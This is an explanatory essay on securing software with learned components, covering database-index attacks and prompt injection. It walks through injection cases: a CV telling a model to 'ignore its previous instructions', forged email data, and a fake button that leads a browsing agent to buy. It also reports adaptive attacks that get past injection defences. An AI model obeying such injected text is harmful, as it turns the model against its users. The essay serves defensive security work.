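# Security risks of deploying learned components in software without security analysis

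## What is a learned component, and what does a security analysis ask about it?

A learned component is a part of a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include spam filters, speech recognisers, and the large language models (models that learn from huge amounts of text to answer requests and continue passages) now built into mail clients, search engines and programming tools. Some databases also contain small models that help them find records faster.

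A security analysis is work that developers do before they release a learned component. They write down what they want to protect and from whom, look for ways the design fails against that opponent, and decide what to change. A team can also skip this work, and it isn't obvious in advance how much harm that will do. Analysis takes time, and defences can make a product slower, less accurate or more awkward to use. Kästner (2025) covers attacks against learned components in the *Security and Privacy* chapter of *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook for engineers, and acknowledges that some of them may seem "rather academic and difficult to exploit in the wild". Whether the analysis is worth doing depends on what attackers can gain, and from which systems.

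### No specification, only a score

A routine that sorts a list of names has a one-sentence specification (the statement of what it must do). The output must hold the same names as the input, in alphabetical order. A tester can check any output against this specification, a reviewer can read the code and argue that it works for every possible list, and when the routine fails, someone can find the faulty line.

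Nobody can write a specification for a spam filter that settles how to classify every message. "Returns true if the message is spam" names the task but doesn't define which messages are spam, and two reasonable people would disagree about some of them. This is usually why developers use a model. *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems* (2020), an account of a university course, describes learned components as the tool for problems whose specification is unknown or would be too complex to write. The developer instead sets a goal and trains a model to meet it.

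To build a spam filter, developers typically collect examples, say a hundred thousand messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until the predictions agree with the marks as often as possible. The developers then run the model on a test sample of messages they held back from training and count how many it classifies correctly. If the score is high enough, they ship the filter.

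*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes the lack of specifications as the recurring difference between learned components and ordinary software, but not as a fundamentally new problem, because engineers have always worked with weak or wrong specifications. That seems right about engineering in general, and it usefully corrects the idea that nothing from conventional practice applies. But it leaves out a difference that is important for security. When ordinary code has a poor specification, a reviewer can still read the code, and each branch is there because somebody put it there. A reviewer can learn very little from reading a model's parameters, and so mostly has to try inputs and see what happens.

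### Where the component sits

The damage from a wrong prediction depends on where in the program the prediction goes.

People use a spam filter for its predictions. If a prediction is wrong, a bad message reaches the inbox or a good one disappears, and the user can see the result and perhaps correct it.

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as sending mail or running code. These actions often happen before a person has looked at the output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual construction as a loop in which the software prompts the model, processes the output (for instance, to pick a function and call it), and feeds the result back in the next prompt.

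A database index tells the database where to find a record, and a learned index uses a model to guess the location. The guess never leaves the system, and a bad one makes the answer slower but not wrong. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses "learned system" for software of this kind, which relies on a model internally to run faster or use less memory. Schuster and colleagues argue that such a model can still have security consequences, because many users often share one database, and one user can cause or measure delays and memory use.

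Real products combine these roles. For example, a moderation model that hides offensive posts and suspends the accounts that posted them is both a product and a trigger for other code.

### Attack surface, trust boundary, threat model

The running example in *Security and Privacy* is an image-sharing site that tries to keep out images that depict or call for violence. A classifier examines each uploaded image, and a language model examines any text in it. The site regularly retrains the classifier on data that began with hand-labelled images and a public dataset. It automatically adds images to this data, labelling them violent if several users report them and harmless if people share them widely without complaint.

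The attack surface of a system is the set of all points at which an attacker can influence it or draw information from it, which is close to NIST's definition. The upload form is an obvious example. The report button is easier to miss because it looks like a customer-service feature, but it writes labels into the training data, as does the share button. The public dataset is also part of the attack surface, since strangers contributed to it. So is the moderation verdict, because anyone can upload an image, watch whether the site removes it, and learn something about the model. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early attempt to organize this field, recommended tracing the surface along the whole path of the data, from the collection of inputs and training examples to whatever acts on the output.

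A trust boundary is a place where data or control passes between parties that trust each other to different degrees. An upload from an unknown member of the public to the company's servers crosses one. A click on the report button crosses the same boundary, but it takes effect only after the next training run, when the click is likely to have been forgotten.

A threat model specifies what is to be protected, from whom, and what that attacker can see and do. Papernot and colleagues define the security of any system relative to its threat model, so calling a component "secure" without one doesn't mean much. What developers want to protect usually falls under confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping data and decisions free of unauthorised changes) or availability (keeping the service running). The attacker's knowledge matters a great deal. A white-box attacker has information about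 the inside of the model or about its training data, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Motive matters too. Kästner compares teenagers who try to get round the image filter for bragging rights with a government's patient, well-funded and skilled hackers. The hackers are much harder to stop, but a site might sensibly worry more about the teenagers because it is far more likely to encounter them.

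### The four questions

Threat modelling means drawing up a threat model and acting on it. Most current methods rest on four questions. The team first asks "What are we working on?", then what might go wrong, how it will respond to each problem, and finally whether it did the job well. Shostack (2024) explains and defends the exact wording of these questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

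The opening question, "What are we working on?", focuses the analysis on the parts the team is changing. People often change it to "What are we building?", but Shostack objects that this commits a team to analysing the entire product, including finished parts that would be expensive to change. For a team adding a model to an existing program, the parts to analyse are the model, its inputs, its training data, and the code that acts on its output. The answer is often a data-flow diagram, which shows which parts exchange which data and marks the trust boundaries.

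"What can go wrong?" is deliberately broad so that people without security training can answer it. "What are we going to do about it?" allows answers other than a fix. A team can reduce a risk, remove it by dropping the feature, pass it to someone else or accept it. The image site might ignore reports from accounts less than a month old, stop training on reports altogether, or accept that it will wrongly remove a few pictures. Any of these can be a good decision if someone makes it knowingly.

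According to Shostack, the question "Did we do a good job?" began as a fairly mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats. It later came to cover whether the effort was effective and efficient. With a learned component, the team already has a test score, which is easy to mistake for an answer to this question.

### What can go wrong with a learned component

Four kinds of attack come up throughout the subject.

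An adversarial input is an input chosen to make a model give a wrong or attacker-chosen result. A spammer makes one by hand by misspelling telltale words. An attacker with a copy of an image classifier can search for one automatically, making changes to a picture that are too small for a person to see, until the prediction changes. Such inputs exist because the model has learned only an approximation of the boundary between categories, such as violent and harmless content, and the attacker looks for places where the approximation is wrong.

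Data poisoning means influencing what a model learns by supplying or altering its training data. Someone who wants another user's picture removed from the image site could upload several similar pictures, use other accounts to report them as violent, and wait for the next version of the classifier.

Training-data leakage happens when someone learns something about a model's training data from its outputs or its timing. Even a leak that reveals only whether a particular record was in the data is serious if the data came from patients with a particular diagnosis. In a larger leak, an attacker may get a language model to reproduce parts of its training text.

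Prompt injection is text that a language model receives as data but follows as an instruction. This can happen because these models receive instructions and data through the same channel. For example, an attacker could use small print inside an uploaded image to instruct the moderation model to report no violence. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or message, and NIST points out that the victim is then often the model's own user.

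### A test score is an average

Suppose a filter classifies 99.9% of its test sample correctly, and an attacker may try 10,000 inputs.

An attacker with no skill might submit 10,000 ordinary bad messages at random. If the filter misses one such message in a thousand and its errors are independent, the expected number that get through is 10. The chance that none gets through is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045 (one in 22,000). After 693 tries, the attacker is already more likely than not to have succeeded. Improving the filter to catch 99.99% of these messages helps, but the same attacker still has about a 63% chance of getting at least one of the 10,000 through.

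A competent attacker doesn't draw at random, and against that attacker the score gives almost no information. Papernot and colleagues put the reason in terms of expected loss. Write D for the distribution of inputs that the model ordinarily meets, and let the loss be 1 when a prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. Test accuracy then estimates

average loss = E[loss(x)], with x drawn from D,

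which weights each mistake by how often its input turns up. The attacker cares about a different quantity:

worst loss = max loss(x), over every x the attacker can submit.

One bad input in that range makes the worst loss 1, however rare the input is in normal use. Papernot and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model has 100% accuracy but still makes many mistakes, all on inputs that have zero probability under D. Testing on samples from D would not reveal these mistakes, but an attacker could still submit the inputs that cause them. Developers also cannot count on worst-case behaviour improving along with the average. NIST reports that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse against adversarial inputs, and that hardening a system against such inputs may lower its accuracy.

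The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which repeated attempts made prompt injection much more likely to succeed. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate was 4.7% for a single strong prompt injection, 33.6% for ten attempts, and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%. The simple arithmetic above therefore overstates the effect of repetition, presumably because some targets resist nearly everything while others fail early. Still, a developer who had seen only the 4.7% figure would have badly underestimated the risk from a patient attacker.

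An attack's success can depend more on the setting than on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment all failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

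Newer models resist prompt injection much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and in a Gray Swan test the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But a clean result on 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% on scenarios of the same kind, and it doesn't limit the failure rate on kinds that the testers didn't think of. After 6,000 attempts to break an AI assistant had failed, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that training had made these attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

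That advice depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do, which test scores don't measure. A spam message that gets past a filter wastes a few seconds of its reader's time, but an agent with access to the same mailbox might forward all the mail in it to a stranger. A failure rate that is acceptable in the filter could therefore be reckless in the agent, even if both ran on the same model.

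## What can go wrong when a model replaces ordinary code inside a system?

Databases are a good place to study this question because developers have built some database components both with and without a model. For example, a conventional index and a learned index take the same keys and return the same records. If an attack works only on the learned index, the cause must be the model or the code around it.

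Most conventional databases find records using a B-tree or its close relative, the B+-tree, which are trees of blocks that hold sorted keys. The database compares the record's key with the dividing values in the top block, follows a pointer to a block below, and repeats until it reaches the bottom. If each block has room for a hundred entries, three levels are enough for a million keys (100 × 100 × 100). Three levels are enough however the keys are spaced, even if somebody chose them to cause trouble.

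A learned index predicts a record's position from its key. Suppose a table holds a million customer numbers in order, 100, 200, 300 and so on. The record for customer number k is then at position k/100, so a single division replaces the whole tree. Real keys are less regular, so the index fits one or more straight lines to the plot of keys against positions, predicts a rough position, and searches nearby until it finds the key. Because of this final search, a bad prediction slows the lookup but never produces a wrong answer.

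### Two root causes

*Learned-Database Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the retitled and published version of their 2022 paper, traces the extra risk in such systems to two root causes.

One risk is that the model adds information flow to the system. Its parameters depend on the data it learned from, so all its later behavior does too. If several people share the database, that data includes other people's records and queries.

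Replacing ordinary code with a model can also remove worst-case guarantees. A B-tree limits how long any search can take, but a model fitted to typical data may have no useful limit.

Schuster and colleagues compare learned components to hardware that programs share, such as a processor's cache and branch predictor. Processor designers faced the information-flow problem with this hardware long before anyone put neural networks into databases. The cache keeps recently used data close at hand, and the branch predictor uses past behaviour to guess which way a program will branch, so that the processor can start work early. Neither part is supposed to change a program's results, and designers could check that it didn't. But a program that times its own memory accesses can work out what another program on the same processor has been doing. In the Spectre attacks, which researchers disclosed in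 January 2018, an attacker trains the branch predictor so that the processor guesses wrongly while it runs the victim's code. The wrong guess makes the processor access memory at a location that depends on a secret, and the attacker then recovers the secret by timing the cache.

The framework for finding weaknesses has three steps, starting with the model and ending with an attack on the whole system. The analyst first establishes what the model learns from and what its output controls, then lists the known machine learning attacks that would work on such a model if the attacker could reach it directly. Usually the attacker can't, because a database user submits queries and records but never sees a prediction. The last step is therefore to check whether someone with only a user's access could carry out one of these attacks indirectly, and what they would gain.

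Some databases use a model to estimate how many rows a query will return, then use the estimate to decide how to run the query. Anyone who can add rows may be able to distort the estimate and slow down a query, possibly another user's. Researchers have already attacked such estimators. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) also lists published attacks on learned Bloom filters (compact structures for testing whether an item is in a set), learned summaries of data streams, and models that recommend which indexes a database should build.

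### What the clock gives away

Schuster and colleagues built exploits against three research systems. Two of these exploits read information from timing.

One targeted BAO, a learned query optimiser. An optimiser decides how a database will carry out a request. To list the customers who bought a certain book, for example, the database could start from the customers or from the orders, and one may take far longer than the other. BAO uses a neural network, trained on the running times of earlier queries, to predict how long each candidate plan will take. The database's existing optimiser still writes the plans, while BAO turns certain methods in it on or off and picks the combination it predicts will be fastest.

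After BAO runs a query and learns from the result, it may choose a different plan the next time that query is run. An attacker with an account on the same database can use this to test a guess about what other users have searched for. If a law firm's staff share a database, one of them could submit a query naming a particular company, time it, and infer whether a colleague has already searched for that company.

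Schuster and colleagues implemented an exploit of this kind and found that the model did leak past queries. Each query probably leaves a fainter trace when the model has learned from more of them. If it has trained on only a hundred queries, each one is 1% of its training data, but in a database that learns from many thousands, each is a much smaller share.

A database without a model also leaks a little in this way, so the difference between the two attack surfaces is easy to miss. After the database runs a query, some of the data it read is still in memory, so repeating the query may be faster. That effect fades as other data replaces it in memory, but BAO can retain the effect for as long as the query stays in its training data.

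The other timing exploit targeted the PGM-index, a learned index that does have good worst-case guarantees. It approximates the plot of keys against positions with the fewest straight segments that keep every prediction within a fixed distance, ε, of the true position. If ε is 128, at most 257 positions are left to search, which takes eight or nine comparisons.

That number depends on the data. Evenly spaced keys need few segments, while irregular ones need many. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, give the growth of the query time as

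query time = O(log m + log ε),

where m is the number of segments. If several users keep their keys in one index, m depends on everyone's keys, so the time of my lookup can depend on your data. Because of the logarithm the effect should be small, and an attacker would need many careful measurements to see it. Schuster and colleagues nevertheless found that users could learn about the distribution of other people's keys by timing queries over their own.

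A B-tree would probably leak less information. Its blocks fill unevenly when keys are inserted one at a time, which reflects its history, but a freshly built B-tree can fill its blocks evenly however the keys are spaced. The PGM-index result also shows that the two root causes are separate, since limiting the worst case did not stop the information flow.

### Making the worst case happen

Attackers exploited code designed for the average case well before learned indexes existed. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) described attacks on hash tables, which programs widely use to look things up by name. A hash function turns each name into a number that determines which of many buckets the name goes into. Lookups are quick when the names are spread evenly, because each bucket holds only a few, but if all the names end up in one bucket, the program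 has to read through the whole list each time.

With b buckets and n random names, the chance that all the names land in the same bucket is (1/b)^(n−1). For a thousand buckets and ten names that is 10^−27, so programmers reasonably ignored it. But an attacker can choose names that collide. Crosby and Wallach searched for short strings that leave the internal state of Perl's hash function at zero when it starts at zero, and found 46 for one version of Perl in about half an hour of computing. Any chain of these strings also hashes to zero, so joining them in threes gave 46³, or about 97,000, colliding names. Inserting n names into a single bucket takes roughly n²/2 comparisons, which is 4.7 billion for that many names.

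Perl took almost two hours to load the colliding names. As a control, Crosby and Wallach gave it names that collided under the hash function of a different Perl version, and it loaded those in about two seconds.

In an algorithmic complexity attack, the attacker sends a small amount of input that causes a disproportionate amount of work. Crosby and Wallach attacked Bro, a program that monitors networks for intrusions, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides. After six minutes, Bro was dropping up to 71% of its traffic. The same kind of attack had much less effect on Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages. Squid took 14.6 minutes to process about 143,000 hostile addresses, compared with 10.6 minutes for random ones. That added 1.7 milliseconds per request, a delay hardly anyone would notice.

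The third exploit by Schuster and colleagues is an attack of this kind on ALEX, a learned index that accepts new keys while it runs. ALEX is also a tree, and its data nodes hold the keys, with gaps to make insertions easy. Each data node covers a range of possible keys, and the internal nodes above hold arrays of pointers to the nodes below them. When searches and insertions in a data node become too slow, ALEX splits the node by dividing its range in half, regardless of where the keys lie within it. If the keys causing the slowdown are close together, they all end up in the same half, and the node that holds them is as slow as the old one.

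Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2024), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, illustrate what happens next. Suppose an internal node covers keys from 0 to 20 and has two pointers, one to each half. Two hundred copies of the key 13 are already in the upper half. One more copy pushes the cost over the limit, and the node splits. Its parent has only one pointer to it and now needs two, so ALEX doubles the entire pointer array. The copies of 13 are still together, however, and the new node has only one pointer of its own, so ALEX has to split and double again. At eight bytes per pointer, the array grows like this:

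| Splits so far | Range that holds the copies of 13 | Pointers | Size of the array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 20 | 2 | 16 bytes |
| 1 | 10 to 15 | 4 | 32 bytes |
| 2 | 12.5 to 15 | 8 | 64 bytes |
| 3 | 12.5 to 13.75 | 16 | 128 bytes |
| 10 | about 0.01 wide | 2,048 | 16 KB |
| 20 | about 0.00001 wide | 2,097,152 | 16 MB |

Without a size limit, 14 more doublings would bring the array to 256 GB. ALEX limits the array's size, normally to 16 MB, but when an array reaches that limit, ALEX creates a new internal node one level down and continues splitting there. Splitting never separates identical keys, so the process continues until the computer runs out of memory.

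Schuster and colleagues used runs of consecutive keys instead of identical ones. As Yang and colleagues describe the method, the attacker samples some existing keys to learn their range, then inserts 10,000 consecutive new keys at a random place, spaced 10^−13 apart if the keys are decimal numbers. Such a cluster is a billionth of a unit wide, so ALEX would have to halve a range 10 units wide about 33 times to get down to that size. In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, the memory use of the index grew exponentially and the index crashed within seconds.

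The attack's effect depended heavily on the data already in the index. Yang and colleagues reran it on four datasets. On two of them, one or two thousand insertions used up all the memory of every machine they tried, including one with 384 GB. On a dataset of longitudes, the attack needed 63 million insertions to exhaust 64 GB and failed on the two largest machines. On the fourth dataset, 200 million insertions added only about 5 GB. The attack works only if the consecutive keys land in a particular part of the tree, and the attacker can't see where that is. Yang and colleagues had a reason to look for weaknesses in this attack because they were promoting their own, but they used its original settings.

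The version of the attack that inserts identical keys exhausted the memory of every machine on all four datasets, after 423 to 692 insertions. It requires no knowledge of the other keys, although the database must allow duplicates. Adding memory doesn't help much. On a machine with 256 GB, the final insertion used 0.84 GB a second, so memory ran out in about five minutes.

Yang and colleagues also found a milder way to waste memory. ALEX enlarges a data node when it is 80% full, which leaves it only 60% full. A node with room for 1,000 keys therefore grows to about 1,335 places as soon as it passes 800 keys. An attacker can look for nodes close to the threshold and push each one over it with a few keys. Choosing the nodes that waste the most space for a given number of insertions is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks how to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable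 items. When the attacker had full knowledge of the index, memory use rose by 13% to 33%. An increase of that size would noticeably raise a company's bill but wouldn't crash the database.

### How much harm can a few bad keys do?

Crashing the database is the extreme case. An attacker might instead turn to data poisoning and insert keys before the index is built.

Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020), in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*, were the first to study poisoning attacks on learned indexes. They point out that poisoning works differently here than in most machine learning, because each inserted key changes the position of every larger key. Suppose the keys are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, so that a straight line predicts their positions perfectly. If an attacker adds 51, 52 and 53, the keys from 60 upwards all move three places while those up to 50 stay put, and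 no straight line can fit all the positions exactly.

Their attacker knows all the legitimate keys and can add up to 20% more. With a single line, the mean squared error rose by up to 100 times. With the two-stage index that started the field, the recursive model index or RMI, it rose by up to 300 times for the whole index and 3,000 times for individual models within it. (The abstract gives 3,000 for both.)

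These figures measure prediction error, not running time, because Kornaropoulos and colleagues had no access to the optimised code for the original index. A mean squared error 100 times larger means predictions typically miss by 10 times as much, since √100 = 10. A database that checks positions one by one has to read about 10 times as many, but one that doubles the width of its search at each step needs only three or four more doublings.

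Later experiments suggest that poisoning a learned index's data before it is built slows lookups fairly little. In *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, Jue (2026) added between 5% and 20% hostile keys to the data before building ALEX, a learned index, and lookups took at most 3% longer. Some were slightly faster, so most of the variation was presumably noise. The indexes held no more than 100,000 keys, which is small for a database.

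Insertions into a running index did more harm, making lookups up to 2.8 times slower. Jue's white-box attacker found the most crowded stretch of the largest node and inserted keys right next to it. The black-box attacker picked keys more or less at random, and by the end often did just as well. Jue takes this as a sign that ALEX is vulnerable even to unsophisticated attackers. That may be right, but it is also unclear how much of the slowdown is specific to an attack, since ordinary growth adds keys too and Jue acknowledges that naturally skewed data can produce similar effects. The B-tree comparison covered only poisoning before construction, so the experiment doesn't show how a B-tree would have performed under the same insertions at run time.

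Sato and colleagues give the clearest comparison with conventional indexes, at a realistic scale of 200 to 800 million keys. Their attack on the PGM-index puts blocks of extra keys right beside legitimate ones, which forces the current segment to end early and a new one to start. With 10% extra keys, the number of segments on one dataset rose from 663 to about 80,000, and the index grew by the same factor of about 120. On the other real-world datasets, the index grew by a factor of between 1.46 and 6.73. The B+-tree grew by a factor of about 1.1, as expected with 10% more keys.

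The most effective attack in the study enlarged the learned index by a factor of 120, from about 10 KB to 1.2 MB, but the B+-tree for the same data was still about 13 times larger, at 15.6 MB. The attack also slowed lookups on that dataset by a factor of 1.22, to 0.79 microseconds. The B+-tree took 0.80, so the learned index lost almost all of its speed advantage.

Sato and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every legitimate key and the value of ε, and who can spend up to 15 hours preparing the keys for one target. They argue that someone with less information could estimate the distribution and attack a local copy first. This approach is plausible because it has worked against other models, but their main results don't measure how much of the effect would remain.

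### What the fixes cost

The researchers ran all of these experiments on their own machines, not on live commercial databases, and gave themselves the access they needed. Their exploits show that the mechanisms work, but not how often an attacker would have such access, or whether a timing difference of a fraction of a microsecond would still be detectable over a network connection with other users' traffic. Yang and colleagues noted that the shared databases they had in mind did not yet use learned indexes. But fixes now matter in practice because, according to Sato and colleagues, Manticore Search, an open-source search engine, has since adopted the PGM-index, and a database called Infinity has adopted a related structure.

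Crosby and Wallach's remedy for hash tables, universal hashing, is a good one. A program picks its hash function at random from a large family when it starts, so an attacker can't work out in advance which keys will collide, and performance stays about the same. The remedy doesn't work for learned indexes. A hash table can put a key in any bucket, but a learned index has to keep its keys in order, and it is fast because it follows their distribution. Scrambling the keys would remove the pattern the index learns.

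Daniel Bernstein's DNS cache, a program that stores internet addresses, had a simpler protection. It stopped searching a chain after 100 entries and treated the item as missing. A cache can do this because it can fetch the item again, but an index that stops early can fail to find a record it holds.

ALEX is hard to fix. Yang and colleagues considered dividing crowded nodes by the number of keys instead of by their range, but the simple linear models in the internal nodes would then no longer fit. Banning duplicate keys would stop their most effective attack, but many applications need duplicates. They also built a patched version that enlarges an overloaded node instead of splitting it. This prevents the runaway doubling, but ALEX then has to keep retraining the model in that node, which the attacker can also exploit. When half of the operations were insertions, attackers who knew the keys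 or their distribution cut the patched index's throughput by a factor of 31 to 1,641. The paper's abstract gives the larger figure, which readers could easily mistake for a result about ALEX as released. For the original version, the corresponding factor was 2.1 to 8.8, though on two of the four datasets memory ran out before they could measure anything.

Filtering out poisoned keys doesn't look promising either, because standard methods discard points that are far from the rest, and the most damaging keys are right next to legitimate ones. A designer could insert the harmful keys in advance, as dummies, to leave an attacker less to gain, but Sato and colleagues point out that the index would then permanently be as large as after an attack. I think their most useful contribution for defenders is a way to calculate an upper limit on the damage. On the dataset where their attack multiplied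 the number of segments by 120, adding 10% more keys could not have multiplied it by more than 196, whichever keys were chosen. An operator can at least plan for that limit, which partly restores the guarantee lost by switching to a model.

Timing leaks are the hardest to fix without losing the benefit of the learned component. A database can stop them completely with constant-time answers, holding every reply until the slowest possible one would have been ready. But people install learned components because typical queries run faster than the slowest ones, so this cancels the speed gain. The learned index ALEX doesn't have a reasonable worst case to wait for. Random delays slow the database less but give weaker protection, because an attacker can repeat a query and average the timings. With 100 times as many measurements, the noise in the average falls by a factor of 10.

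Schuster and colleagues consider leakage inherent in any system where several parties share a learned component. The remaining option is to give each customer a separate model. Each model then has less data to learn from, and together the models take more memory, which may be acceptable for a few large customers but not for a million small ones. Restricting who can insert keys applies the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access its task needs. This helps against poisoning and memory attacks, but not against attacks by users who only read and time their own queries. If a single trusted program does all the reading and writing, there may be nobody to defend against, but someone should still check where the keys come from, because a program that stores whatever strangers submit will also store keys chosen by an attacker.

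## Why can developers not simply check the inputs?

Most programs check that untrusted input has the expected form before using it. This is called input validation, and it often works for ordinary code. If a shop's order numbers always have eight digits, its website can reject anything else, and an attacker can't do much with eight digits.

A surname is harder to check, because real surnames contain all sorts of characters. Attackers have exploited this for nearly 30 years through SQL injection. Programmers have a reliable defense against SQL injection, but there is no equivalent for language models.

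### SQL injection

Programs send requests to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname, and the programmer builds the query by joining strings:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
```

If a customer types Smith, the database receives this command and returns the Smiths' orders:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'
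```

If the customer types O'Brien, the database receives this instead:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The apostrophe in "O'Brien" closes the quotation after the O, so the database treats "Brien" as part of the command and reports an error. An attacker can exploit this by typing an apostrophe followed by SQL, such as a condition that is true for every row, which makes the database return everyone's orders.

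The website could reject apostrophes, but then Ms O'Brien couldn't find her order. It could also escape them, which means adding a character that tells the database to treat the apostrophe as ordinary text. Escaping works if the programmer remembers it every time. A parameterised query is safer:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?"
run(query, [surname])
```

The database reads the command with a placeholder in it and works out the structure before it receives the surname. The surname arrives separately, and the database only compares it with the surnames it has stored. This is true whatever an attacker types, so the programmer doesn't have to decide which names look suspicious.

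### A language model reads everything as one text

The best-known comparison with language models comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published it in December 2025. It describes a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds each candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

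The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. A database enforces the separation between a command and the data in its placeholders, but the model has no placeholder for the CV. Developers do put special markers between their own instructions, the user's request and any documents, and their software can stop outsiders from typing those markers. But the model has only learned from examples to treat the marked parts differently.

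David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable" version of a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Developers can make attacks less likely and less harmful, but a language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

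This argument rules out the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives. A learned behaviour can still be very reliable, so experiments are needed to measure how often attacks succeed.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that escaping also works badly for language models. Many mail tools pass messages to a model in JSON, a text format that uses quotation marks and braces to separate fields such as sender and body. An attacker can write a message body that looks like the end of one email and the start of another, apparently from a colleague. If the mail tool escapes the quotation marks, an ordinary JSON parser still reads the message as one email, but language models often read it as two. In tests on six models with JSON data such as emails and calendar events, the forged data ended up in the answer 31% to 43% of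 the time, depending on the model.

The forgery can work without the right punctuation. With GPT-5.2, forgeries with escaped quotation marks worked 41.8% of the time, and those with dollar signs in place of quotation marks worked 38.8% of the time. Choi and colleagues cut the success rate to 3% or less by stripping quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from all untrusted text. But web addresses and file paths need some of those characters, and the models' accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

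Forged data can do harm without containing any instruction. Choi and colleagues describe a product review that includes a fake "Read More" button, labelled with the number the browsing agent has assigned to the real "Buy Now" button. An agent that tries to open the rest of the review then buys the product. The attack worked on three real browsing agents but failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which labels buttons with random codes that an attacker can't predict.

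### Pictures and sounds

A program that accepts photographs can check each file's format and dimensions, and confirm that every pixel consists of three numbers from 0 to 255. These checks help because attackers can use malformed files to exploit bugs in the code that opens them. But every grid of numbers in that range is a valid picture, and nobody can write down a rule that picks out the ones a classifier will get wrong. A filter for pictures that look tampered with would have to be another learned component, which would make its own mistakes.

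Developers also can't rely on format checks for audio from a microphone. A recording is a long list of air pressure measurements, and any such list is a possible sound. The format doesn't show whether a spoken command came from the device's owner or from a television.

Much early research on adversarial inputs studied changes to pictures that people can't see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argued that real attackers seldom need to hide their changes. Someone uploading a violent image to an image-sharing site doesn't mind if it looks cropped, tilted or badly lit, as long as people can see what it depicts, and someone who wants a self-driving car to fail to detect a stop sign can cover the sign.

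*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that training image classifiers on a fixed set of altered pictures quickly failed to protect them against new ones. Only generating fresh attacks throughout training made classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack that the training included. A classifier that has learned to withstand invisible changes to pixels may therefore still fail on a tilted photograph.

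### What happened when attackers adapted

Developers have tried to make language models separate instructions from data. Some run a detector, a second model that flags incoming text resembling an injection. Some mark the untrusted text with special characters and tell the main model to treat it as data. Others train the main model to rank instructions by source, so that it obeys the developer and the user but ignores commands in documents.

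These defences often seem effective against a fixed list of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker watches how the defence responds and revises the attack. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's own restrictions, and the rest were meant to stop prompt injection.

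Marking data kept the success rate of fixed attacks as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, from 2% to 96%. They got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. In a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

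Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when the defence was a detector, showed them its confidence score after each try. They tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure the resources this would take, so their figures are poor predictions of what an ordinary criminal would achieve. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On one small model, the best fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

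Another difficulty for detectors is that many successful injections read like ordinary office notes. One that worked for Nasr and colleagues was written as a new company policy on rescheduling meetings. A detector strict enough to stop it would also stop a lot of real mail. Detectors also miss kinds of attack they weren't trained on. Choi and colleagues ran Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, on 935 injected instructions and 108 pieces of forged data. It flagged 326 of the instructions and none of the forged data.

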